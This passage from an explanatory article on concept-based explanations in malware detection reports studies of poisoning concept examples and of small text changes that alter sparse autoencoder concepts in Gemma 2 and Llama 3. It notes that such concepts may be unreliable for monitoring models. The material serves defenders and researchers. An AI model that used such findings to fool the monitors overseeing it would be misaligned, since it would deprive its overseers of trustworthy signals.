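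An attacker may also interfere with the concept itself by tampering with its examples. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2023) reports attacks of this kind that mislead TCAV on image models, and describes the concept examples as a single point of failure. Malware analysts often collect examples from public sources, so they should record where each one came from and confirm its behaviour themselves. Drift detectors are another possible target, and *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines attacks on them. DREAM's developers tested accidental labelling errors but left deliberate attacks for later work.

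### How stable are sparse autoencoder concepts?

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small deliberate changes to a text could alter the concepts an SAE identifies in it. The researchers used published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3, which are general-purpose language models rather than security classifiers. The texts included harmful requests, news headlines and reviews.

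The researchers mainly measured the share of the most active latents that two texts have in common. After a deliberate change, a text typically shared only 20–30% of these latents with its original version. When they changed a text to imitate an unrelated one, the overlap between those two texts nearly doubled. They could also switch off about 90% of the individual latents they targeted.

The language models' own activations seemed much less affected. Linear classifiers trained on those activations could still recognise broad properties, such as whether a request was harmful. Their rate of missed cases rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and often by less than one. Li, Srinivas and colleagues conclude that SAE concepts may be unsuitable for monitoring models without further processing, and suggest using such tests to filter out unreliable latents.

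Three details qualify the result. The texts had only 5 to 30 tokens, so even a small change could affect much of the meaning. The linear classifiers recognised only broad properties, which can survive when a narrower one changes. The attacks also didn't target these classifiers, so their stability doesn't show that a CAV would resist an attack aimed at it.

A harmless synonym swap also changed roughly 30% of the most active latents, although it didn't switch any of the individually selected latents on or off. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) likewise found that changes in sets of active latents don't correspond to changes in meaning as people judge it. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), the latents that failed after rewording were mostly rare.

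### Checking verdicts and explanations separately

A defender can't assume that an explanation is stable because the verdict is, or the reverse. Alharbi and Syed describe work on network traffic and memory data in which SHAP and integrated-gradients attributions changed although the predicted label stayed the same. In the firmware experiment by Georgiades and colleagues, most verdicts became wrong while the explanations hardly changed.

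| Verdict | Explanation | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | The concept has drifted, or someone has manipulated it | Programs with known behaviour |
| Different | Same | A small change has crossed the decision threshold | The exact contributions and the score |
| Different | Different | The program has changed, or someone has manipulated it | What the program does in a sandbox |

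A monitoring system would need to compare verdicts to detect the attacks on the firmware detector, and compare explanations to detect when code injection no longer appears in them.

An analyst can check for concept drift with a small set of recent programs whose behaviour a sandbox has confirmed. The analyst first tests last year's CAV for code injection on them, then fits a new CAV to some of the programs and tests it on the rest. If the old CAV fails and the new one works, the detector still encodes code injection, but in a different direction, and replacing the CAV is enough. If both fail, the detector may no longer encode code injection along a single direction. The analyst should stop using that concept in explanations, even if the detector's accuracy hasn't changed.
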